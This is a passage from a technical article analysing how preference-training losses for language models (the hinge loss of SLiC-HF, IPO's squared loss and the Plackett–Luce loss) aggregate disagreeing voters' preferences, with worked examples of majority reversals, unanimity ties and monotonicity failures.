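Once the majority's preferred response leads another by more than δ, the majority's comparisons have zero loss and no longer affect the gap. Only the minority's comparisons still do, and their loss falls as the gap narrows. This matters little for one pair, but it matters more with several responses, because the pairs cannot all have a margin of exactly δ.

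The margin δ must be positive. If δ = 0, giving every response the same reward makes the loss zero, and Ge and colleagues exclude such losses for this reason. Every positive δ gives the same ranking, because multiplying δ and all the rewards by the same positive number multiplies the total loss by that number. We can therefore set δ = 1.

Some set of best rewards always consists of multiples of δ. To see this, we take any best rewards and group the responses whose rewards differ by multiples of δ. No margin between two groups is at a kink, so sliding one group up or down changes the total loss at a constant rate. That rate must be zero because the rewards already minimize the loss. We can then slide the group, without changing the loss, until its rewards differ from another group's by multiples of δ, and repeat this until only one group is left.

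### Agony in directed graphs

Research on social networks has studied the same problem under another name. *Finding hierarchy in directed online social networks* (Gupte, Shankar and colleagues, 2011) introduced a measure called agony for arranging the members of a network in levels. Suppose that managers mostly email their subordinates. An email to a lower level then adds no agony, an email within a level adds 1, and an email to someone k levels higher adds k + 1.

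*Tiers for peers* (Tatti, 2019) extends agony to weighted graphs. An arrow from u to v contributes its weight times max(0, r(u) − r(v) + 1), where r(u) is the level of u, counted from the top. If each arrow runs from winner to loser and is weighted by the number of wins, and the reward is minus the level, then the total agony is exactly the hinge loss with δ = 1. Agony allows only whole-number levels, but Tatti proves that dropping this restriction does not lower the minimum.

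This link lets us compute the best rewards in polynomial time. If every violated arrow carried the same penalty whatever the size of the violation, the problem would be NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient algorithm always solves it.

The link also provides a simple check on any claimed minimum. The margins around a cycle of comparisons, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, add up to zero, so the hinge costs of a cycle with L comparisons add up to at least L. For any set of cycles that share no comparisons, the total loss is therefore at least the number of comparisons in those cycles. *Faster way to agony* (Tatti, 2019) uses this bound and credits Gupte and colleagues with showing that the largest such bound always equals the minimum loss.

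### From a tie to a reversal

In the standard case of the test electorate, the best rewards are a = b = 1 and c = 0. The five comparisons between a and b each add a loss of 1, the two voters who prefer c to a each add a loss of 2, and the pair b and c adds none, for a total of 9. The cycle check gives the same total. One cycle runs from a to b to c and back to a, two run from a to b and back, and one runs from a to c and back, which makes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 comparisons.

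No other rewards reach this minimum. With c fixed at 0, a small change in one reward raises the total loss at the following rates:

- raising a: 1
- lowering a: 2
- raising b: 1
- lowering b: 4

For combined changes these rates add up, because the margin between a and b is in the middle of a straight piece.

If a share x of voters prefers a, the tie has a loss of 3 − 2x per voter, and the majority ranking with rewards 2, 1 and 0 has a loss of 5 − 5x. The majority ranking therefore has the lower loss when x exceeds 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3 the tie is the only optimum, and at 2/3 any reward for a between 1 and 2 is equally good. The logistic loss has the same switching point, but below it the logistic loss puts b first, while the hinge loss ties a and b.

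The tie can also survive SLiC-HF's regulariser, which acts like an extra voter who picks y_ref as the best of all the responses. Suppose a, b and c are the only possible responses and each of the 15 comparisons adds one regulariser term with the same y_ref. For any λ below about 0.115, the optimal rewards do not change, whichever response is y_ref, because the hinge loss rises steeply enough away from its kinks to outweigh the regulariser's effect.

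With three responses and a consistent majority, the hinge loss never produces a strict reversal. Let p, q and t be the winning shares for a over b, a over c and b over c. The hinge loss returns the majority ranking if 2p + q and 2t + q are both above 2. Otherwise it ties the neighbouring pair with the smaller majority.

These conditions give a failure rate to compare with the sampling experiment of Noothigattu and colleagues, who drew each share uniformly between 50% and 100%. If the shares are rescaled to U, V and T, so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, the conditions become 2U + V > 1 and 2T + V > 1. For a given V, each condition holds with probability (1 + V)/2, so both hold with probability ((1 + V)/2)², which averages 7/12 over V. The hinge loss therefore fails PMC in 5/12 of the datasets, or 41.7%, compared with 16.7% for the logistic loss. Apart from borderline cases, the hinge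 failures are all ties and the logistic failures are all reversals. Whenever the logistic loss reverses a pair, the hinge loss ties the same pair.

More responses turn the tie into a reversal. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, d, e and two rank b, c, d, e, a. The majority ranking is a, b, c, d, e, since a beats every other response 3–2 and the voters agree on the rest. The hinge loss instead has a unique optimum at

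b = 3, a = c = 2, d = 1, e = 0.

All voters rank b, c, d and e in that order, which spaces their rewards one unit apart, at 3, 2, 1 and 0. To come first by a margin of 1, a would need a reward of 4. For each of the two voters who rank a last, its comparisons with b, c, d and e would then be wrong by 1, 2, 3 and 4, giving hinge losses of 2, 3, 4 and 5. The total loss would be 28. With the other rewards fixed, the total is 23 if a's reward equals b's, 21 if it equals c's, and 24 if it equals d's.

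We still have to show that changing the other rewards cannot lower the total loss. At a kink, a pair's push can take any value between its values on either side of the kink. Because the total loss is convex, the rewards are optimal if we can choose these values so that the pushes on each response sum to zero. In the table, a positive push raises the first response's reward and lowers the second's by the same amount.

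| Pair | Margin | Possible push | Chosen push |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | −1 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| a, c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a, d | 1 | −2 to 1 | −1 |
| a, e | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 to 5 | 2 |
| c, d | 1 | 0 to 5 | 3 |
| d, e | 1 | 0 to 5 | 2 |

The remaining pairs have margins above 1 and unanimous votes, so they contribute no push. The pushes sum to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0 on a, −2 + 2 = 0 on b, −1 − 2 + 3 = 0 on c, 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 on d, and 2 − 2 = 0 on e. Every chosen push at a kink lies strictly inside its range, so changing any of those five margins would raise the loss. Together these margins fix all the reward differences, so the optimum is unique.

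With δ = 1, the value Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments, a policy that could produce only these five responses would assign a probability of about 52% to b and about 19% to a. This assumes plain log-probabilities and no regulariser.

The same kind of electorate shows how the result depends on the number of responses. A share x of the voters ranks response a first, the rest rank it last, and all voters agree on the order of the other responses.

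| Responses | b strictly first | a and b tied | a strictly first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | never | x from 1/2 to 2/3 | x above 2/3 |
| 4 | x from 1/2 to 3/5 | x from 3/5 to 3/4 | x above 3/4 |
| 5 | x from 1/2 to 2/3 | x from 2/3 to 4/5 | x above 4/5 |

Four responses are therefore enough for a strict reversal if the majority is slightly smaller, such as four voters against three. In all three rows, the logistic loss ranks *a* first at the same shares as the hinge loss, but it ranks *b* first throughout the range where the hinge loss ties *a* and *b*.

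### Unanimous preferences can end in ties

The exchange argument used for the logistic loss also rules out unanimity reversals for the hinge loss, but it does not rule out ties, which do occur.

Suppose six voters rank six responses: a, b and x1 to x4. Four voters put a first, b second and the x's below them. The other two put the x's first, then a, then b. Half of each group ranks the x's in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, and the other half ranks them in reverse. All six voters prefer a to b. Both a and b beat each x by 4–2, and the x's tie with each other 3–3.

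The loss is lowest when a and b have reward 1 and every x has reward 0. Raising a would reduce the loss on the six comparisons between a and b at a rate of 6. But a already leads each x by 1, so a wider lead would not reduce the loss for the four voters who prefer a. It would increase the loss for the two who prefer the x's on four comparisons each, at a total rate of 8. Lowering b would also reduce the loss on the comparisons between a and b at a rate of 6, but it would narrow b's lead over each x. For each of the four x's, this would increase the loss at a rate of 4 for the voters who prefer b and reduce it at a rate of 2 for the other two, a net increase of 8 in total.

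Balancing the pushes confirms that no combined move helps. The pair a and b pushes a up by 6 and b down by 6. Each x can push a or b by any amount from −2 to 2. If each x pushes a down by 1.5 and b up by 1.5, the pushes on a and b cancel, and so do the two opposite pushes on each x. These amounts lie strictly between −2 and 2, so the tie is the unique optimum, and no choice of δ breaks it.

With the log-ratio variant, a policy at this optimum keeps whatever preference the supervised model had between a and b, even though all six voters agree. An and colleagues list the hinge loss as satisfying Pareto optimality, which is correct only if ties are acceptable. Ge and colleagues show that the hinge loss fails both Pareto optimality and PMC under linear rewards.

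The logistic loss avoids the tie because its slope has no jumps and never reaches zero. When a and b move slightly apart, the effects on their comparisons with the x's cancel to first order, whereas at a kink both moves raise the loss. On the six-voter electorate, minimizing the logistic loss gives about 1.09 for a, about 0.35 for b and 0 for each x.

The change from a logistic loss to a hinge loss can be gradual. SimPO, another direct policy training method, uses a logistic loss with a target margin γ and a constant β that controls how sharply the loss bends there. Wu and colleagues prove that its gradient approaches that of the hinge loss as β grows. For β = 10 and γ = 0.4, a setting they use for Gemma2-9B, the lead of a over b in this electorate is about 0.27, and for β = 100 it is about 0.04. A smooth loss therefore protects a unanimous preference in principle, though sometimes by a very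 small margin.

### How close the hinge loss comes to a Borda count

The six-voter tie also shows that the hinge loss does not rank responses by Borda score, although An and colleagues label it "Borda-like scoring". Response a has 22 wins and b has 16, so a Borda count ranks a above b.

The difference comes from how the hinge loss weights wins. Suppose each pair is compared N times. If an opponent's reward is less than δ from a's, the net upward push on a's reward from that pair is a's wins minus its losses, which equals twice its wins minus N. If the opponent is more than δ below a, only the losses contribute, and the net push is a's wins minus N. If the opponent is more than δ above a, only the wins contribute. An additional win therefore counts twice as much against a nearby opponent as against a distant one, whereas a Borda count weights all wins equally.

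While all margins are below δ, every win has the same weight. If training starts from equal rewards, as in the log-ratio variant when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, the first steps therefore change each reward in proportion to its response's wins minus losses. When each response has its own free reward, this gives exactly the Borda order. On the test electorate, the first steps are proportional to 2 for a, 4 for b and −6 for c, so b takes the lead and a catches up only at the optimum. In the six-voter electorate, they are proportional to 14 for a and 2 for b, so stopping early preserves the unanimous preference that full training would turn into a tie.

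This early phase could last a long time in practice. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.05, so the log-ratios of two responses have to differ by 20 before the push stops. The policy would have to raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, relative to the supervised model. The example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses a constant of 0.1, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000.

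Other settings reach the threshold much sooner. Wu and colleagues use log-probabilities per token and thresholds of at most 1, and in one of their runs the share of pairs past the threshold rose from 48% to 58% between training steps 200 and 400. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) shows that these pairs have exactly zero influence on further training under the hinge loss. Wu and colleagues regard this as useful filtering of easy examples. But if voters disagree about a pair, the loss filters out only the comparisons that agree with the current ranking, while the dissenting comparisons still contribute their full gradient.

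## The squared loss of IPO

The squared loss is smallest when the preferred response leads by a fixed target margin, and it penalises both wider and narrower leads. If each response's reward can vary freely and every pair is compared equally often, this penalty does not affect the ranking, because minimising the loss ranks responses by their Borda counts. The loss then preserves every unanimous preference and reverses the same majorities as the logistic loss. If some pairs are compared more often than others, winning a comparison can lower a response's reward, and the loss can reverse a unanimous preference.

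### Why IPO replaced the logistic loss

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to address a problem with the logistic loss when raters are unanimous. If every rater prefers y to y′, the loss has no finite minimizer, so the best policy never produces y′. The coefficient that keeps the policy near the reference model (β earlier, τ here) then has no effect.

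Small samples make the problem common. If 80% of people prefer y, three raters will all choose y about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the fit then treats the preference as certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model.

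They trace the problem to a general objective. Let μ be the distribution that generates the responses for comparison, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the share of people who prefer y to y′. Training maximises the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)), with y drawn from the policy and y′ from μ, minus τ times the policy's distance from the reference model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). This function has no upper limit. Raising a share from 98% to 99% increases it by 0.70, about as much as going from 50% to 67%.

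IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so a one-percentage-point increase in preference probability counts the same at any starting probability, and the total gain is bounded. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls the method "preference model free" because it does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. But IPO still gives each response a single number, its log-ratio to the reference model, so it has to aggregate the preferences of voters who disagree.

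### The target margin and the optimal policy

Write p(y ≻ μ) for the win rate of y against a response drawn from μ, counting a draw of y itself as half a win. The best policy under IPO's objective satisfies

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = p(y ≻ μ)/τ + a constant for the prompt.

The log-ratio therefore rises in a straight line with the win rate. A smaller τ stretches all the differences but never changes their order.

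Estimating every win rate would be expensive, so Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derive a loss for single comparisons. Let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They enter each comparison twice, once in each order, with a label of 1 when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. The two entries cost

(h − 1/τ)² + h² = 2 · (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant.

IPO's squared loss sets a target margin of 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a unanimous vote between two responses multiplies the odds of the preferred one by e⁵ ≈ 148 relative to the reference model. For a 3–2 vote, the best margin is one fifth of the target, or 1, which multiplies the odds by e ≈ 2.7.

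For a single pair, the average label does not equal the difference between the two win rates. Minimising the loss still recovers the win rates because the discrepancies cancel when summed over all pairs. The proof requires μ to generate both responses in each pair independently.

If there are two responses, the vote is unanimous, and μ and the reference model are both uniform, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. IPO then gives the preferred response a probability of 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% for every τ.

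Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small three-action policies for 18,000 steps. In one dataset, each pair of actions appeared once and the results formed a ranking. DPO always converged on the top action, whereas the formula for IPO's optimum gives probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23% when τ = 1. They also report that DPO eliminates an action that never wins, while IPO keeps it. However, the dataset they print for this case contains only two comparisons, both between the other two actions, with one win each. Neither DPO nor IPO would change a uniform policy on this data, so the printed list is probably missing a comparison.

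### Least squares as a Borda count

Let T be the target margin, and suppose that a won a share p of its N comparisons with b. Writing m for r(a) − r(b), the cost of this pair is

N · [p(m − T)² + (1 − p)(m + T)²] = N · (m − T(2p − 1))² + a constant.

Here 2p − 1 is the net vote share, which is wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons. Minimising the total loss is then a least-squares problem of finding the rewards whose differences are closest to T times the net vote shares.

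At the minimum, the slope with respect to each reward is zero. For response a, this gives

Σ N · (r(a) − r(x)) = T · (wins of a − losses of a),

where the sum runs over the other responses x. If there are k responses and we choose the constant so that the rewards add up to zero, the left side equals N · k · r(a), and

r(a) = T · (wins of a − losses of a)/(N · k).

This is the Borda ranking again, as for the logistic loss, but here the rewards themselves are a linear function of the Borda scores.

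Least-squares ranking is much older than IPO. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) traces it to Thurstone (1927) and Horst (1932). *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) develops it into HodgeRank and describes the resulting scores as a generalisation of the Borda count to incomplete and unbalanced data.

On the test electorate, wins minus losses are 4 for b, 2 for a and −6 for c. With T = 1, their rewards are about 0.27, 0.13 and −0.40, so IPO ranks b first although three of the five voters prefer a. Like any Borda count, IPO switches to a only when x passes 2/3, so PMC fails for every x between 1/2 and 2/3. Because IPO and the logistic loss always produce the same ranking, the logistic loss's failure rate in the sampling experiment and its limit on overridden majorities also apply to IPO.

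Under these conditions, the rewards never reverse a unanimous preference or turn it into a tie. If every voter prefers a to b, then a wins all N of their comparisons and does at least as well as b against every other response. Its wins minus losses exceed b's by at least 2N, so its reward is at least 2T/k higher. This guaranteed gap shrinks as the number of responses k grows, and with ten responses it is only a fifth of the target T.

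HodgeRank also shows why the majority loses. It splits the votes into a part that fits a ranking and a remainder that does not. The split for the test electorate with T = 1 is as follows.

| Pair | Net vote share | Fitted reward difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.20 | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| b over c | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| c over a | −0.20 | −0.53 | 0.33 |

The remainder is a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by the same amount. Rewards cannot represent any of it, so the fit discards it. The majority preferences contain no cycle, but a's lead over b in the votes comes entirely from the cyclic part, and without it b is ahead by 0.13.

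Because the two losses agree, one of the examples used to show that they differ is doubtful. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe four actions, of which action 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beats action 2 99% of the time but beats actions 3 and 4 only 25% of the time each. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, they report that IPO picks action 4 and DPO picks action 1, and they attribute the difference to the 99% win rate. But action 4 wins 75% of its comparisons on average and action 1 only about 50%, so if all pairs are compared equally often, minimizing the logistic loss also ranks action 4 first. The difference must have another cause, such as uneven sampling of the pairs or unfinished training.

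### The effect of the sampling distribution

If μ produces some responses more often than others, the comparison counts are unequal, but IPO's optimum still follows p(y ≻ μ), the win rate of y against μ. This win rate is a weighted Borda score in which comparisons with more frequent responses count for more. Unanimity still holds if the raters for each pair are a fair sample of all voters, because when everyone prefers a to b, the win rate of a exceeds that of b by at least half the combined probability of a and b under μ.

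Majority reversals do depend on the weights. On the test electorate, the win rate of a minus that of b is

0.1 · μ(a) + 0.1 · μ(b) − 0.4 · μ(c).

This is positive when c makes up less than a fifth of the samples. A developer can therefore move the short answer a from second place to first by generating fewer rambling answers, without any change in voters' preferences.

In online versions of IPO, the current policy generates the responses, so training changes the weights. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that looks for a policy no other policy beats by majority preference. On the test electorate, the policy produces c less often as it trains, which weakens b's advantage. With a uniform reference model and τ below about 0.43, the policy settles with a as the most probable response. With a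 larger τ, c stays above a fifth of the samples and b remains the most probable response.

### A win that lowers the winner

The squared loss fails monotonicity, and three comparisons are enough to show it. Suppose a beat b once and b beat c once, and let T = 1. The margins a − b and b − c can both equal 1, so the loss is zero and a leads c by 2. Now a rater compares a with c and also chooses a. The target for this comparison is 1, but the existing lead is 2. The new minimum satisfies

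(u − 1) + (u + v − 1) = 0 and (v − 1) + (u + v − 1) = 0,

where u is the margin a − b and v is the margin b − c. The solution is u = v = 2/3. By beating c, a has lost ground to both b and c, and c has gained on both of the others.

The order of responses can change too. Suppose raters compare a fourth response d only with b, and d wins nine times out of ten. The loss is lowest when d leads b by 0.8. Before a's win over c, a leads b by 1 and ranks first. Afterwards, a leads b by 0.67, so d ranks first.

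*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves a form of monotonicity for many preference losses and explains why the theorem doesn't cover IPO. The theorem requires the loss on a win to keep falling as the margin grows, but IPO's loss rises once the margin passes its target. The proof calculates how the best margin shifts when someone adds a comparison with a very small weight. If the minimum is well defined, the direction of the shift depends only on the slope of the loss. Under IPO, adding a win therefore lowers any margin that is already above the target, and this holds in a neural network too.

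*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) describes a different failure that comes from shared features. If *a* has a feature value of 1 and *b* has 2, then preferring *a* to *b* lowers the feature's weight. This lowers *a*'s reward, but it lowers *b*'s by twice as much, so the margin between them still moves in *a*'s favor. Under IPO, the margin between winner and loser can shrink.

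Under IPO, the effect of a rater's answer depends on whether it adds a comparison or changes the outcome of an existing one. *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014) studies least squares alongside other ranking methods. It proves that if the number of comparisons stays fixed and one result improves for a at c's expense, a's rating rises, c's falls, and no other response gains on a. In the example above, a leads c by 2 if the rater skips the question, by 4/3 if the rater chooses a, and by 0 if the rater chooses c. A rater who prefers a should therefore answer honestly if the developer requires an answer, but would do better to skip the question if possible.

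This problem arises because IPO treats every win as a measurement of exactly T. Bareilles and colleagues also describe a squared loss for raters who report how much better one response is. They prove that under this loss, with free rewards, reporting a stronger preference for a response never lowers its reward relative to any other. If the rater in the example could report that a beats c by 2, all three comparisons would fit perfectly and a would lose no reward.

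Least squares can also use targets that depend on the vote. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) describes a version that fits reward differences to the log-odds of each pair's result. A unanimous vote has infinite log-odds, and this version leaves out such pairs. On the test electorate, it therefore fits only the two 3–2 votes. Response a comes first, as the majority wants, but b and c tie even though all five voters prefer b to c.

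### Dominance reversals with unequal counts

With unequal counts, the squared loss can violate even the strict Pareto condition of Noothigattu and colleagues. The table gives wins and losses for a and b. In addition, y beat x 1000–0.

| Opponent | Record of a | Record of b |
|---|---|---|
| x | 90–0 | 0–1 |
| y | 9–0 | 8–1 |
| each other | 2–1 | 1–2 |

Response a is better on every count. *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (2015) gives the least-squares equations for arbitrary counts, in which each reward difference has a weight equal to the number of comparisons. With T = 1 and x = 0, they are

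- for a: 102a − 3b − 9y = 100
- for b: 13b − 3a − 9y = 5
- for y: 1018y − 9a − 9b = 984

The solution is b ≈ 1.32, a ≈ 1.11 and y ≈ 0.99, so b ranks first.

Response a's 90 wins over x cause the reversal. The 1000 comparisons between y and x keep y's reward about 1 above x's. Response b was compared mostly with y and won, which puts its reward well above y's. Response a had even better results against y, but its wins over x pull its reward towards 1. If we delete those wins, the rewards become about 1.96 for a and 1.53 for b. Adding them back one at a time lowers a's reward, which falls below b's at the seventeenth win.

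The exchange argument that works for the logistic loss fails here. Swapping the two rewards moves a from 1.11 to 1.32. The margins for the 90 wins over x were already above the target, so their combined loss rises from about 1.0 to 9.4. The other comparisons fit somewhat better, but the total loss still rises by about 5.7. The logistic loss does not penalize wide margins, and on the same data it puts a ahead of b by about 1.45.

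The exchange argument also works for the squared loss when the counts are equal. The loss for each pair contains a term N · m², which penalises wide margins, and a term proportional to the net vote share. If a and b have faced x equally often, swapping their rewards leaves the sum of the first terms unchanged, so the change in loss depends only on the votes. If a has faced x 90 times and b once, the penalties do not cancel.

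In this example, the loss reverses dominance in the counts rather than a unanimous preference, because b won one of its three comparisons with a. A reversal remains even without the disagreement. Suppose every voter ranks the responses a, b, y, x, and we drop the three comparisons that contradict this ranking, leaving a–b 2–0, a–x 90–0, a–y 9–0, b–y 8–0 and y–x 1000–0. The squared loss now gives b about 1.62 and a about 1.12. This is a unanimity reversal, even though every recorded comparison agrees with every voter. The logistic loss has no finite minimum on these data, but it approaches its lower limit only as a's lead over b grows.

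Counts like these can arise only by chance if μ generates both responses independently, as IPO's derivation assumes. They can also arise when developers choose which pairs to compare. In a knockout tournament like the one in SLiC-HF, for example, strong responses appear in more comparisons than weak ones, and the pairings depend on earlier results.

### Is the penalty worth its cost?

The penalty on wide margins does prevent the problem that led to IPO. Under the squared loss, a unanimous vote has a finite best margin that does not grow with the number of raters. More generally, least squares has a unique solution whenever the comparisons connect all the responses (Csató, 2014, *Methodological and applicational issues of paired comparison based ranking*). It does not require the chains of wins that the logistic loss needs, so even a response that never loses gets a finite reward under IPO.

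*On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (Csató, 2015) shows that least squares also preserves an order shared by two datasets when developers merge them, provided that each pair has as many comparisons in one dataset as in the other. This number can differ from pair to pair. The probit loss sometimes breaks a shared order even when every pair has the same number of comparisons in both datasets.

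Researchers who study which axioms ranking methods satisfy have mostly approved of least squares. *Paired Comparisons Analysis* (2011), the working paper that preceded the 2014 article, describes maximum likelihood and recursive Buchholz, a form of least squares, as very well behaved. *University rankings from the revealed preferences of the applicants* (2018) recommends least squares and describes earlier findings on it as mainly positive. This approval counts for less in preference training than it seems to. A chess tournament has a fixed number of games, so it makes sense to ask how a player's rating responds to a better result. But developers keep adding comparisons to their preference datasets, which makes the failure of monotonicity matter.

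Adding a penalty on the squared rewards could repair this. It turns least squares into the generalised row sum method, which González-Díaz and colleagues also found to perform well. Csató gives an upper bound, based on the numbers of comparisons and responses, for the method's parameter. At that bound, the method ranks a above b in the dominance example, but it ranks y above both, although a beat y 9–0 and b beat y 8–1. This is because the penalty shrinks the rewards of responses with few comparisons more, and y has more than 1000 comparisons.

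The same penalty works better with the logistic loss. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on the average loss, a unanimous vote puts the rewards of two responses about 1.6 apart, whether ten or ten thousand raters agree. Swapping two rewards does not change the sum of their squares, so the exchange argument still holds and the dominance reversal cannot occur. Bareilles and colleagues' theorem for convex losses also applies and guarantees that an added win never narrows the winner's lead over the loser. Preventing overfitting therefore does not require a loss that penalises wide margins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues do not test this alternative. They compare IPO with an unpenalised logistic loss on problems with three or four actions and leave tests on language models to future work.

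## The Plackett–Luce loss on rankings of several responses

The Plackett–Luce loss treats a voter's whole ranking of several responses as one observation. With free rewards and complete rankings of the same responses, it never reverses a unanimous preference or turns one into a tie, but it can reverse a majority preference. On the test electorate, it ranks response *a* first only when *a*'s share exceeds about 0.692. The threshold is 2/3 for the logistic loss fitted to the same rankings split into pairs. If we turn every ranking upside down, the share that the majority needs under Plackett–Luce falls to about 0.549, so the result also depends on the direction of the rankings.

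### A ranking as a series of choices

In this model, a voter builds a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining response. Write w(a) = e^(r(a)) for the worth of response a. The probability of picking a from a set is its worth divided by the total worth of the set, so a ranking y₁, …, y_K has probability

P(y₁, …, y_K) = Π w(y_k) / (w(y_k) + … + w(y_K)),

where the product runs over the places k = 1 to K. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, added up over the voters. The factor for last place is always 1, because only one response is left. Only the ratios of worths matter, so we can scale them to add up to 1. With worths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a, b and c, the ranking a, b, c has probability 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.45.

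*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) traces the model to Luce's choice axiom of 1959 and to a separate derivation by Plackett in 1975. Under the axiom, the odds of picking a rather than b do not depend on which other responses are on offer. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes the model equivalently as a race. Each response's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean e^(−r), and the ranking is the order of arrival. Exponential times are memoryless, so once the winner has finished, the others in effect start a new race, and the second choice follows the same rule as the first.

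### Whole rankings or split pairs

A developer who has rankings can instead split them into pairs and fit the logistic loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) reports that the developers of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, did this with all K(K − 1)/2 pairs from each ranking of K responses. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) points out that this treats each pair as an independent result. If the three pairs among three responses were independent, they would have eight possible outcomes, but two of these are cycles, which no ranking can produce.

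Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods in theory, assuming linear rewards and voters who all follow one Plackett–Luce model. Both estimates converge to the true rewards as the number of rankings grows. The whole-ranking fit has the smaller variance in the limit, so it needs fewer rankings for the same precision. Their finite-sample error bound is worse for the whole-ranking fit, because it grows with K only for that method, but they attribute this to a loose analysis. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, prove that several such estimators converge as the number of responses grows and describe a trade-off between precision and computation.

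The gain in precision can be small. If all K responses have the same true reward, the variance formulas simplify, and the split version needs

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1))

times as many rankings, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. That is 4% more for three responses and 12% more for seven, the largest number that people should rank at once according to a recommendation that Zhu and colleagues cite.

DPO has a Plackett–Luce form too. With the implicit reward in place of the reward, the probability of picking y from a set becomes

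(π(y)/π_ref(y))^β / Σ (π(z)/π_ref(z))^β,

where the sum runs over the responses z in the set. The rest of the loss is unchanged, so the results below for free rewards also apply to a policy that can take any form.

Researchers still use both methods. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses the Plackett–Luce loss to learn a reward from rankings of segments of an agent's behaviour, with a vision-language model supplying the preferences. The paper objects that splitting rankings into pairs keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) extends a privacy method to labels that name the best of K responses. These are research methods, so they are weak evidence of how developers train deployed models. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) uses the names Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce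 interchangeably, which is harmless for pairs, but the two losses can pick different winners when people who disagree give longer rankings.

### Why unanimity survives

Suppose every voter ranks all the responses and puts a before b, but the best-fitting worths have w(a) < w(b). We swap the two worths and look at the probability of one voter's ranking.

If we include the factor for last place, the numerators multiply to the product of all the worths, which the exchange doesn't change. The denominators are the total worths of the sets from which the voter picked. Until the voter picks a, each set contains both a and b, and after the voter picks b, each contains neither, so these totals stay the same. In between, the sets contain b but not a, and their totals shrink because b now has the smaller worth. There is at least one such set, since b is still available right after the voter picks a.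 The exchange therefore makes every voter's ranking more probable, which contradicts the assumption that the original worths were best.

If r(a) and r(b) are equal, raising r(a) and lowering r(b) by the same small amount improves the fit. The product of the numerators again stays the same. The totals of the sets that contain b but not a fall in proportion to the change, while the totals of the sets that contain both rise only with its square, so the decrease outweighs the increase when the change is small enough. A tie is therefore never optimal, and the loss satisfies the strict form of Pareto optimality.

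*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) shows that the best rewards are finite only if the rankings contain the same chains of wins that split pairs require.

Monotonicity also holds when we add a single choice between a and b, because the loss is convex and raising one response's reward lowers the predicted probability of every other response in the same set. It can fail when we add a whole ranking, because a ranking contains several choices. Adding the ranking a, b, c also adds a win for b over c, and this can raise b's reward by more than the first choice raises a's.

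### Majority reversals on the test electorate

The Plackett–Luce loss is at its minimum when voters pick each response as often as the fitted model predicts. Last place doesn't count as a pick, since the voter has no choice left to make. In the standard case of three voters against two, the worths that minimize the loss are about 0.530 for b, 0.324 for a and 0.146 for c.

| Response | Times picked | Predicted among first choices | Predicted among second choices |
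|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| b | 5 | 2.65 | 2.35 |
| c | 2 | 0.73 | 1.27 |

Response b comes first, which is a majority reversal. All five voters rank b first or second. Response a loses twice in each of the two minority voters' rankings, first to b and then to c.

With the reward of a set to 0, the Plackett–Luce loss gives b a reward of 0.49 and c a reward of −0.80. The logistic loss on the same rankings split into pairs gives 0.31 and −1.24. Plackett–Luce therefore gives b a larger lead over a, and the difference grows when a policy is trained on these rewards. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives a and b equal probability, the Plackett–Luce form of DPO makes b about 135 times as probable as a, compared with about 21 times for split pairs.

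To find the switching point, give a and b the same worth w, which leaves 1 − 2w for c. Per voter, the conditions for b and a are

1 = w + x · w/(1 − w) and x = w + (1 − x) · w/(1 − w).

The first gives x = (1 − w)²/w and the second gives x = 1 − (1 − w)². Both give x ≈ 0.692 at w ≈ 0.445.

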